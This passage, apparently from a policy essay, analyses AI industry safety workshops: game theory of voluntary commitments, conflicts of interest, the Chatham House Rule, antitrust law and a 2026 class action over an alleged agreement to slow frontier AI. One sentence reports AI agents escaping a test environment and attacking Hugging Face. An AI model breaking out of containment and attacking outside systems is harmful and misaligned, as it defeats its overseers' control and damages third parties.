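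Maxwell and colleagues also assume that voluntary cuts are binding, as when a company builds them into its production equipment. A chatbot company can undo a safeguard much more easily than a factory can replace its machinery. Glachant's *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (2004) drops this assumption. In his model, the regulator can punish a broken promise only by asking for a law later, and the company gives less weight to later costs. Suppose the company in the example counts a cost a few years away at half its value. The threat worth 40 today is worth only 20 as a later punishment, so the company will comply with a guideline only if it costs 20 or less. It might still sign a stricter one with no intention of complying, because signing delays the law.

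In Glachant's model, the polluter also lobbies, which weakens the eventual law and lowers L. Lobbying costs money, so a company that avoids a legislative fight saves that money as well. A company can therefore consistently attend a workshop and lobby against a bill, since both reduce what it expects to pay.

The relationship between p and voluntary action isn't always linear either. In Lyon and Maxwell's *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (2004), an activist group decides whether to campaign for a bill, and p is the chance that the bill passes if it does. In an example worked from their equations, a campaign costs the group 4% of what the law is worth to it. At a 5% chance of success, a campaign is barely worthwhile, so the industry makes a small concession to prevent it. At 50%, preventing a campaign would require conceding almost everything in the law, so the industry prefers to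 risk the bill passing. At 95%, the bill would almost certainly pass, so the industry again does better by making a concession, this time slightly less than the law requires.

The first of these cases may explain why companies sometimes act when a law seems unlikely. Lyon and Maxwell point to the 28 companies that joined the Chicago Climate Exchange and promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 4% while the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. A guideline can therefore survive a drop in p, but guidelines that survive at very low p tend to cost companies little.

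Voluntary action can even backfire. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2016) shows that if a law passes anyway, regulators may demand more from companies that have already shown they can do more. A chatbot company that demonstrates a good way to detect suicidal users might later have to meet that standard, while its rivals argue that they can't.

### Free riding

When a law threatens a whole industry, a company that does nothing still escapes it if the others do enough to satisfy the legislature. Each company would therefore like the others to make changes while it carries on as before.

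Dawson and Segerson give an example with two identical companies that each emit 10 units of pollution. The government wants the total down to 16 and will tax both companies if they miss the target. If both cut to 8, each earns 96. If one cuts to 6 and the other doesn't cut at all, the first earns 84 and the second earns 100. If neither cuts, the tax leaves each with 64. Each company earns the most when the other makes all the cuts. But if its rival refuses to cut, a company still earns more by cutting alone than by accepting the tax. So one company makes all the cuts, and the industry still meets the target.

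That is fairly good news for pollution, but I doubt it carries over to chatbots.

A company can't make up for a rival's dangerous chatbot by making its own twice as safe, whereas it could make up for a rival's emissions by cutting twice as much, because pollution adds up. If a teenager dies after talking to the rival's chatbot, legislators may well regulate both companies.

### When a meeting can change the outcome

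Whether talking helps depends on what a company gains by not complying when its rival does. Suppose two chatbot companies are considering a limit on how long teenagers can chat. The table shows invented payoffs for two versions of their situation, with company A's payoff first in each pair.

| Company A | Company B | Version 1: assurance game | Version 2: prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Complies | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
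| Complies | Does not | 0, 6 | 0, 12 |
| Does not | Complies | 6, 0 | 12, 0 |
| Does not | Does not | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

In the assurance game, or stag hunt, A does best by complying if B complies (10 against 6) and by holding out if B holds out (4 against 0). Both would like to comply, but neither wants to be the only one and lose its teenage users to the other. If A thinks the chance that B will comply is t, complying is worth 10t to A and holding out is worth 6t + 4(1 − t), so complying is better once t is above one half. Hearing B's head of safety give a launch date at a meeting could be enough to raise t above that level.

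In the prisoner's dilemma, the only change is that a company that holds out while its rival complies now gets 12, perhaps because the teenagers who switch products are worth more to it than the industry's good name. A then does better by holding out whatever B does (12 against 10, or 4 against 0), so more confidence in B won't change A's choice. The two companies may have an excellent discussion and still both hold out.

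Even in the assurance game, a company that intends to hold out has a reason to promise compliance, because it gets 6 instead of 4 if its rival complies. A commitment with a date and a feature that outsiders can check is therefore more credible than a statement of support made in private.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply this kind of game to AI companies. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They worry about a race in which each company spends less on safety to release sooner, its rivals respond in kind, and all of them end up with riskier products than they wanted and much the same place in the race. They identify five things that make cooperation likelier, and each corresponds to a number in the example:

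- high trust, a greater belief that the other company will comply (t);
- shared upside, a better result when both comply (the 10);
- low exposure, a smaller loss from complying alone (the 0);
- low advantage, a smaller gain from holding out while the other complies (the 6 or 12);
- shared downside, a worse result when neither complies (the 4).

A workshop mainly affects trust. It may also correct mistakes about the other factors, for instance if companies overestimate how many users a safeguard would drive away. Changing what a company actually gains by holding out usually takes outside pressure, such as fines, lawsuits or customers who refuse to buy. Companies sometimes ask for such pressure themselves. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft's call for regulation requiring companies to reduce the risks of facial recognition.

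Competing year after year may also make companies more willing to comply. Each can stop complying if the other does, and the fear of that may turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, which is a good argument for shared tests. It works less well when AI advances very fast, because a company that expects a decisive lead has little reason to fear later retaliation.

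Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their model is too simple. Companies can comply partly or neglect safety without meaning to, and it may be unclear whether a company has kept an agreement. The advantage of being first may also be small, which would weaken the incentive to race. Wildeford is more confident that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma and concludes that voluntary commitments will probably have to become binding. Whether companies face this dilemma likely depends on the safety measure. Showing a crisis line is a small burden and most large chatbot companies already do it, while limiting teenagers' chats could drive users away. To tell whether a measure creates the dilemma, outsiders would need figures on how many users leave for a less careful rival, and companies have little reason to publish those.

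### Companies' other motives

Companies can also learn from one another. Leibowicz and Saltz, who convened the suicide-prevention workshop, argue that AI companies mostly work separately on the same problems, such as deciding when to pass a conversation to a human reviewer or the police. They say some companies therefore fail to adopt solutions that others have already found, and that this harms users. They think companies can share warning signs and the results of interventions they have tried, even where privacy, liability and competition prevent them from sharing data.

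Conveners naturally think meetings are useful, but companies' own statements partly support this view. Leibowicz and Saltz quote a post in which Anthropic admitted that users' intentions are often ambiguous and that the right response isn't always clear. The product teams that everyone.AI consulted before the iRAISE Lab likewise named the design decisions that troubled them. These statements show that companies need help, but it is an inference that they come specifically to hear about their rivals' incidents. A company that has had a bad incident also has good reasons to keep quiet about it.

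Legal exposure is another likely motive, especially now that families are suing over deaths linked to chatbots. Wildeford explains that courts often judge whether a company was negligent by looking at what similar companies do. A safety practice can become common enough to count as industry best practice even if not everyone follows it. A company that helps write a guideline can therefore influence the standard a court may later apply to it, and one that follows the guideline has a better defence. Its lawyers also have a reason to keep the text vague, since a plaintiff could use any precise promise against the company. Wildeford documents the legal mechanism, but the motive is inferred, and companies are unlikely to state it publicly.

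Reputation matters even when no law is likely. In Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), companies with no active regulator still regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott. Several AI companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, released safety frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, when officials and journalists were paying attention. The timing suggests they cared about the audience, though the summit may just have given them a deadline.

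Some people at these companies also want their products to do less harm. Askell and colleagues believe that many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society, and they treat the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case. Their jobs give them a reason to say this, but also some knowledge of the people involved. A company with sincere concern will accept a cost higher than p times L. The free-rider problem remains, because a company that cares about users may still fear losing them to one that doesn't.

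### What academics and clinicians get

Academics have the clearest documented motive, which is access to data. Leibowicz and Saltz say mental health researchers need access to real-world systems to develop evidence-based recommendations. Stanford's summary of the HAI workshop includes the same complaint. Researchers rarely get data at a workshop, but they may learn what a company records and whom to ask for it.

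Clinicians can also influence a product before it harms someone. Traditional mental health research takes years to produce a clinical recommendation, while a chatbot company may change its model several times in that period. A psychiatrist who explains to a product team why an abrupt referral can feel like abandonment might affect more conversations in a month than a journal article would in years. Leibowicz and Saltz note that many organisations rely on the same small pool of clinicians and people with lived experience, so joint meetings also save these people time.

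Academics may also come to meet company staff and in the hope of funding, though this is mostly inference. A researcher who meets an engineer at a workshop may later get a reply to an email, a joint paper or a grant. Few academics would list a grant among their reasons for coming, and many may not have thought about it, but the possibility still gives them something to lose if they are difficult at the workshop.

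## Who is invited, who pays and who is missing

A convener usually starts with people it already knows and asks them for more names. This is quick, and people invited this way tend to attend, but the guest list ends up reflecting the convener's own network, which can be small. For example, Neugnot-Cerioli and two other people named in her report on the iRAISE Lab are also listed as contributors to *AI Companions*, by Polgar and Ferentinos. That document is a set of recommendations from All Tech Is Human, which runs a network of people interested in responsible technology. Because of this overlap, the concern about emotional dependence in both documents shouldn't be counted as two independent opinions.

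A membership organisation such as Partnership on AI can start with its list of members, but it has to look further for anyone who never joined. A more careful method starts from the problem. For a meeting on companion chatbots, the convener would list who uses them, whom they could harm, which companies would pay to comply with a guideline and which officials might enforce it, then find a guest for each group. The main benefit is that the convener can see who is missing before the meeting.

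Open calls have gaps too. All Tech Is Human surveyed its whole network about AI companions and received 108 responses, with 17.8% from academia, 16.9% from the tech industry, 14.9% from civil society (nonprofits and campaign groups) and 4% from government. Of the respondents, 13.9% expected companions to have a net positive effect on society over the next ten years. Polgar and Ferentinos call the survey non-scientific. People who follow a responsible-technology group probably worry about companions more than most users do.

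Conveners can't make companies attend, and some decline. Companies with careless products have the most to fear from a discussion of good practice, so they may well be the most likely to stay away. Replika and the maker of Grok were missing from the Stanford and Anthropic workshop, though their absence alone doesn't show whether they declined or weren't invited.

Cost keeps others out. Two days in New York is a trivial expense for Microsoft, but a charity with four staff that sends one person loses a quarter of its workforce for those days and must also pay for a hotel. A five-person startup is in much the same position. A parent who attends may lose wages, and guests from abroad need a flight and perhaps a visa.

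### What the convener could lose

A company that co-hosts a workshop knows its own product and may be able to persuade rivals to attend, but it has a stake in the result. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) recounts how Google sponsored and planned a conference to shift a debate about antitrust law, and invited a "token Google critic, capable of giving some semblance of balance".

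A university has a stronger claim to independence, though some of its money may come from the same companies. About a third of the funding of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, came from industry. Abdalla and Abdalla think the risk of losing that money must affect what the institute does in public, but they concede that the funding may not be why it has kept quiet about ethical problems at the companies that fund it.

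Membership nonprofits depend on keeping both companies and their critics as members. The founders of Partnership on AI included Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020). Being in the majority didn't necessarily give these groups most of the influence.

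A government institute can run on public money, so it should be the most independent of the four. But one expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that some government posts exist only if an outside party pays for them, and that companies can provide the money. Another recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums. The two facts may be unrelated, but a company that knows the host's former staff can find out early what the host is planning.

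Who funds a convening probably matters less than what the convener would lose if a company withdrew. A co-hosted workshop might collapse. A nonprofit would lose a member and whatever that member pays, and a university might lose a grant. A government institute would mainly lose information, and it can bring the company back by hinting at legislation. But that hint also gives company staff a reason to speak less openly, so a government institute may learn less than the other conveners even though it is the most independent.

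### Academics with ties to companies

Academics are supposed to balance the companies at a workshop, so their own ties to industry matter. Abdalla and Abdalla checked the websites and CVs of research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from any of 14 large technology companies. Of the 149 professors whose research funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from at least one of the companies. When they also counted funding during graduate study and past jobs, the figure rose to 125 of 148 (84%). By this broader count, 32 of the 33 professors who had published on AI ethics or fairness had ties to the companies.

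The 84% figure excludes 119 of the 267 such professors in the four departments, because there was too little public information to tell whether they had any tie. The true share could be anywhere from 47%, if none of them had one, to 91%, if all of them did. The 84% may be too high, because a single grant listed on a web page is enough to establish a tie, while ruling one out requires a fairly complete CV. For the ethics researchers, though, even the lowest possible figure is 65%. A tie could also be as slight as an old internship, and Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that four elite universities don't represent all of academia.

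Studies that count papers instead of people find lower shares. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searched almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences for funding acknowledgements. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of papers acknowledged money from industry and 51% acknowledged public or nonprofit money. The 10% is a minimum, because it counts only funding that authors chose to mention. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) checked 58,687 papers on language processing for authors employed by or affiliated with companies. It found at least one on 27.65% of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024.

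The most detailed recent evidence comes from research on social media. The preprint *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. On 49% of the papers, at least one author had worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recently enough that the journal's rules called for disclosure. Fewer than half of those papers disclosed the tie. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had such a tie, but those who had written six or more of the 295 papers almost always did.

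If AI research follows the same pattern, a convener who invites the most famous professors will mostly get people with company ties, but could find plenty of independent researchers among the less famous.

An industry tie doesn't prove that someone's judgement is biased, but evidence from other fields is worrying. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times likelier to reach favourable conclusions than studies without industry money. In social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that company ties were unusually common in work on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in work on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. They can't show that the money caused this, since companies may simply support researchers who were already interested in the safer topic. Either way, a convener who draws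 on this pool gets more expertise on users' mistakes than on product design. A chatbot workshop, for example, might spend more time on teaching teenagers about AI than on whether the product rewards long conversations.

### Who chooses the question

Someone usually chooses the topic of a convening before the participants arrive. Neugnot-Cerioli explains that the iRAISE Lab decided during early conversations with company product teams to start with teenagers aged 13 and over, partly because 13 is often the minimum age for using the products unsupervised. Yet one British survey she cites found that nearly two-thirds of children aged nine to 17 had used a chatbot, so some users are very likely under 13. Starting with the companies made the results more useful to product teams, as intended, but it also postponed work on younger children.

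The guest list can shape a convening's conclusions as well as its agenda. In January 2025 the organisation Fathom brought 180 leaders from government, business, academia and civil society to Middleburg, Virginia. According to Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2025), one of two ideas that drew particularly strong consensus was that the United States must lead the world in AI. Guests from Brussels, Beijing and Nairobi would probably not have agreed. The Middleburg attendees also thought that a more diverse range of people should help shape AI.

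In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in general. The experts worked in government, universities and civil society. Most were American, and none was then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel, meaning influence over what policymakers discuss and how they see it. A British expert gave the example of workshops for policymakers that frame which harms of AI are salient. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in ten and the control of information in nine. These counts indicate how common each concern is among experts, though the sample wasn't random, and they don't measure how much any channel changes policy.

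Most commentators on AI governance use "regulatory capture" to mean that established companies back strict rules to keep out newcomers. Wei and colleagues define it more broadly to include lobbying for weaker rules. They consider a policy captured only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, legislators copying a weak industry guideline into law would be capture if the public were worse off as a result. A workshop full of company staff isn't capture, and neither is a weak guideline that no official reads. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had.

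The majority feared weak rules, or none, more than strict rules designed to keep out small rivals. Small companies still have reason to worry when they aren't invited. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend more. A guideline based on practices the biggest developers already share could have the same effect. Cohere, a smaller developer, has objected to a standards body led by three companies.

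Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are far more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which sorts the methods of capture into 27 types and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. The articles covered the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. They want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but say their study doesn't measure how far it extends. News coverage of a fight over a law is bound to include a lot of lobbying, so the count is better evidence of the variety of methods than of their success.

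### Access Now leaves the Partnership on AI

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership on AI in about 2019 with reservations. In *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it called ethical principles only a first step and said it also wanted binding safeguards. It resigned on 13 October 2020.

In its resignation letter, Access Now complained that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. It had found no sign that membership changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Members also disagreed so radically that the resulting publications were of little use to an organisation with firm positions. Access Now wanted "red lines", including a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the best-known sellers of facial recognition, were also members. The Partnership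 had published an educational resource on the technology but had taken no position on whether anyone should use it.

Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied through VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time and the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. As evidence of progress, she said Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest to detect deepfakes. She also said work on fairness and transparency had influenced several companies, but declined to name them. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could do the most good.

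Lyons answered the complaint about slowness better than the complaint about influence, because a company can enter a contest without changing any product and nobody can check an unnamed example. But Access Now was only one member. The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had all led or supported bans on facial recognition, were still in the Partnership when Access Now left. The Partnership also took a firm stand against algorithms that assess defendants before trial, though its largest members probably had less money at stake there.

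Better chairing wouldn't have solved the problem behind this dispute. A body that needs agreement from both the sellers of a product and the people who want to ban it can't recommend a ban, so it publishes something educational instead. If the people who want the ban then leave, the next text is easier to agree on but represents fewer views. Privacy groups had faced the same choice of whether to stay or leave in 2015, when they walked out of US talks on facial recognition.

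### When a small expert meeting is the better choice

Inviting more people has drawbacks. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable because regulators need its technical knowledge. An engineer is also more likely to admit a failure to 30 specialists than to a public hearing. Wide consultation is also slow. Wei and colleagues want civil society to have more access to policymaking, but they acknowledge that wide consultation could delay policy and call for research into faster methods. If a chatbot has started to miss signs of suicide risk, six months is probably too long for a convener to spend finding a representative guest list.

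Specialists in a room together tend to treat every question as one for specialists. The former congressional staffer compared debating companies on technical details to debating the military on its own strategy. In both cases, the other side knows far more of the statistics and can always produce new ones. The British expert worried that a political question many groups have a stake in can become a technocratic one, which leaves those groups with nothing to say.

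So the right size for a meeting depends on the question. A small group of engineers and clinicians can work out how to test whether a chatbot loses track of a user's suicidal remarks over a long conversation. But they have no special authority on how far an adult should be free to depend on a chatbot, and if they answer both questions in one document, their expertise on the first gives their opinion on the second undue weight.

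### Remedies

Publishing the guest list is the easiest remedy, and several AI convenings do so at least in part. The Coalition for Health AI named all 16 members of its work group on wellness apps. Neugnot-Cerioli names her contributors and lists the participants in a follow-up session at the Paris Peace Forum in October 2025, where OpenAI, Google, UNICEF, the French government and young people discussed the project. Partnership on AI thanked some of the participants in its suicide-prevention workshop by name. In 2020, it published its list of members but rarely revealed which ones had contributed to a particular paper. Fathom identifies speakers only as "the first panelist" and "the second panelist", so readers can't tell whether a remark about frontier labs came from someone who works at one.

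An invitation list doesn't show who pays the people on it. For papers on language processing, Bosten and Kleinberg suggest that authors declare conflicts of interest in a short statement or checkbox when they submit. A convener could put the same question on its invitation form, but it would have to check the answers. Among 227 social media papers whose authors declared no competing interests, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 42% had ties that called for disclosure. In AI policy, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accuses five of the 17 people who wrote an article on evidence-based AI policy, including a vice president at Meta, of failing to disclose ties to companies.

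Abdalla and Abdalla consider disclosure inadequate because it only announces that a problem exists. They favour "sequestration", ending or severely cutting financial relationships between researchers and the industry. For a chatbot workshop, that would exclude many of the people who know the products best. Abdalla and Abdalla admit that critical research is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies control, and they want laws to force companies to open those systems to unaffiliated academics.

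A convener can also limit company seats, but the limit may achieve less than it appears to. Suppose a workshop reserves 10 of its 40 places for companies, 20 for academics and 10 for everyone else. If 84% of the academics (about 17) have some tie to a large technology company, as in the four departments, 27 of the 40 guests have a company connection. Even at the lowest possible share of 47%, the total is 19. A sensible limit would therefore count recent grants and consulting as well as employers, and ignore old internships.

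People who can't afford to come need money for travel and lost wages. This money should come from the convener's general budget, because a bereaved parent may find it hard to criticise a chatbot company that has paid for her hotel.

Finally, a convener can print dissenting statements next to the main text. Fathom records some disagreements, such as whether to recruit skilled immigrants or train Americans first, but doesn't name who held each view. Readers therefore can't see whether companies were on one side and their critics on the other. Access Now put its disagreement in a resignation letter. A signed dissent in the Partnership's publication on facial recognition would have reached the policymakers who read it, and might have given Access Now a reason to stay.

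## Confidentiality and competition law

Many conveners start by promising participants that they won't have to go on record, but a signed dissent requires someone to do so. Companies find it easier to discuss their failures under that promise, though outsiders then can't see who argued for what. If the participants are competitors, competition law applies to what they agree, even if the meeting is private.

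### What the Chatham House Rule hides

Under the Chatham House Rule, participants are "free to use the information received", but may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation" of a speaker or any other participant. Chatham House also allows a convener to apply the Rule to only part of a meeting.

Suppose an engineer tells a workshop held under the Chatham House Rule that her company's chatbot stopped giving out a crisis number after about 60 messages. A psychiatrist who hears her may publish the finding and design a test around it, but he must not name her or her company, or reveal that either attended. The rule keeps her name out of the press, but it doesn't protect her company's secrets, because every rival in the room may use what she said. Chatham House suggests going off the record for meetings that need something stricter. Readers of the psychiatrist's article can't check the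 claim, because they don't know which product to test or whether the company has fixed the problem.

The "modified" Rule at Partnership on AI's suicide-prevention workshop is slightly looser than the original. The original already conceals organisations as well as people, and the modified version lets participants consent to being named. The organisers also thanked four AI companies by name, which the original Rule, read literally, would not allow. Outsiders therefore know that these four took part, but not what any of them said.

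Neither version is easy to enforce. Chatham House's code of conduct requires its members to observe the Rule, but a guest at another organization's workshop has usually just agreed to it on arrival. A guest who breaks it might damage their reputation and not be invited back. The Rule also doesn't bind a court, which can order participants to testify or hand over their notes.

### A summary that binds nobody

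In December 2024, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a closed-door workshop in Singapore. More than 20 researchers and professionals from over six countries discussed how to test AI systems for safety. Concordia AI (2024) published a summary, warning that it reflects "some common views" and that readers should not assume the participants endorsed all of it.

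Parts of the summary are still strongly worded. For example, if a model crosses a risk threshold, its developer "must implement interventions" that match the severity of the risk. The summary also suggests that formal testing standards may be premature. A company whose employee attended could welcome the remark about standards and ignore the one about interventions without having to explain why. The summary credits one proposal, for early warning systems, to "some participants" without giving a number.

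The disclaimer is honest. To find out who supported each paragraph, the organisers would have needed answers from more than 20 people, many of whom would have had to ask their employers. The summary is still useful as a source of ideas, such as a jointly developed set of open safety tests, but nobody can use it to hold a participant to anything in it.

### The arguments for and against secrecy

The main argument for secrecy is that companies will discuss their failures only if nobody can quote them. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that legal worries and competition already limit what companies share. The Singapore summary similarly warns that companies may report fewer incidents if regulators punish them too harshly for reporting. It suggests rewards for openness, such as certification or easier access to capital, and penalties for companies that don't report.

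This is plausible, especially while families are suing chatbot companies over deaths. But the evidence comes from people who organise or attend closed meetings, and a company would probably ask for confidentiality whether or not it planned to be candid. Confidentiality also removes only one of the engineer's reasons to keep quiet and leaves others, such as the presence of rivals.

The argument against secrecy is clearest when a proposal fails. Suppose six companies discuss a limit on how long teenagers can chat. Five would accept it, but the sixth refuses, so the convener leaves it out of the guideline. Under the Rule, nobody may reveal which company refused. That company can keep saying publicly that it cares about teenagers, and a legislator who wants to ask about the refusal doesn't know which company to contact. Any academics who let the convener print their names have also lent their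 credibility to a text that may be weaker than they wanted.

A convener can partly address both concerns, because companies mostly need secrecy to discuss failures, while critics mostly object to secrecy about decisions. The session on failures could follow the Chatham House Rule, and a later session could record each organisation's position on each recommendation. Some companies would stay away or send someone too junior to take a position, but those that took part would not have to defend their incidents in public, only their opinions.

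### How US competition law limits the discussion

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts have two ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

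Some agreements are illegal "per se", or automatically, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets, rig bids or restrict output. Once a court puts an agreement in this category, it doesn't ask whether the agreement did harm or whether the companies meant well.

Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". They consider the restraint's nature, history and purpose, then weigh its benefits for competition against its harms. A shared safety test might pass because it helps customers compare products.

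It is less clear whether safety counts as a benefit in its own right. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence. An unnamed antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety gains against harm to competition.

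In the US, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection by requiring courts to judge them by their effects. If the partners notify the government of the venture, a successful plaintiff can collect only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Organisations that write standards get similar protection, but the companies taking part do not. To qualify, these organisations need the openness, balance and appeals process that Circular A-119 describes, so an invitation-only workshop would probably not qualify. Holland & Knight consider the Act only partial protection for companies that want to slow AI development together.

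### From shared tests to agreed delays

The competition-law risk depends mainly on whether companies are exchanging technical information or making business decisions together. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats discussion of model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques as less risky than discussion of release dates, investment in training, conditions of deployment and the pace of innovation. The table applies this distinction to topics a chatbot workshop might discuss. The middle rows are a matter of judgement, because no court appears to have ruled on an AI safety agreement.

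| What the companies do | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share test methods or reports of failures | Lower | Each company still decides what to build and when to release it |
| Help write a guideline that each may adopt or ignore | Fairly low | Companies decide separately, though a costly guideline could hurt small rivals |
| Agree that all of them will add a safety feature | Moderate, higher if the feature limits use | They have jointly settled part of each product's design |
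| Tell one another when they plan to release products | Higher | Rivals can use the dates to coordinate |
| Agree to delay a product or slow down training | Highest | A court may see a restriction of output |

Competition lawyers would worry much more about rivals agreeing to limit teenagers' chats than about them agreeing to show a crisis line, though both are safety features. Showing a phone number hardly affects how much anyone uses a chatbot. A shared limit would mean that rivals had agreed to supply less of their product to some customers, which starts to look like a restriction of output even if all the child psychiatrists at the meeting support it.

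Competition law complicates the theory of why meetings help. In the assurance game described earlier, hearing a rival's launch date for a safeguard could be enough to make a company comply. But an antitrust lawyer would worry about that conversation, and would worry more if the companies promised each other to go ahead together. It is safer for each company to decide alone and announce its decision publicly. Rivals can still respond to the announcement, although one company has to go first.

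Mondaq advises companies to define a project narrowly, limit exchanges of commercially sensitive information, keep making their own decisions and check whether the arrangement would shut out competitors. A workshop might need a written agenda and a lawyer who can stop a discussion of release dates. Good minutes would also help participants show later that they didn't make an illegal agreement, so companies may have a legal reason to want better minutes than the Chatham House Rule requires.

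### The September 2026 class action

The argument over competition law became more concrete on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of the most capable models. He was responding partly to an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Holland & Knight, companies following his plan could agree that a model that reached a certain capability must pass certain safety checks before its developer continued. They might also limit the computing power used in training. His proposal to give outside evaluators employee-like access to each company carries less legal risk, because a company can do it alone.

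Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (which makes Grok) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this makes a subscription worth less, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

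The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

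The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement looks thin so far. Altman wrote that he agreed with the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, but he didn't promise Anthropic any particular speed. The plaintiffs also claim that talks began months earlier and cite a July statement by senior staff at several AI companies. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the signatories said competition was too strong for any company to slow down alone, and they called on governments to help. The plaintiffs say they accept companies asking governments for help.

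Private contacts between the companies may matter more. Three days before the suit, OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs will presumably want to see notes of those talks. They would also have to show that an agreement harmed subscribers. That could be hard, since OpenAI had already paused some of its training for its own reasons after the July attack.

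The court has so far dealt with who belongs in the case. In late October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other companies and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published on 16 November, reports that the judge refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided since then whether the companies made an illegal agreement, or even whether the claims can go to trial.

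### Do companies need a waiver?

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. He asked the government to mediate safety discussions between the companies, or at least make them possible, and said the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work, and Lehane, also of OpenAI, saw no need for the three companies to get a waiver before discussing safety. Lehane compared their work to that of airlines, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

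The two companies disagree less than it seems. Lehane was talking about discussions already under way, while Amodei also wanted the leading companies to agree on limits to the rate of progress. A company can believe it may legally compare safety tests with a rival and still want protection before it agrees to train its next model more slowly.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, though he stressed that this was his personal opinion. He thinks they are asking for barriers that would protect them from new competitors (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, a smaller developer, similarly argued that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust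 waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026) went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and called the request a ruse.

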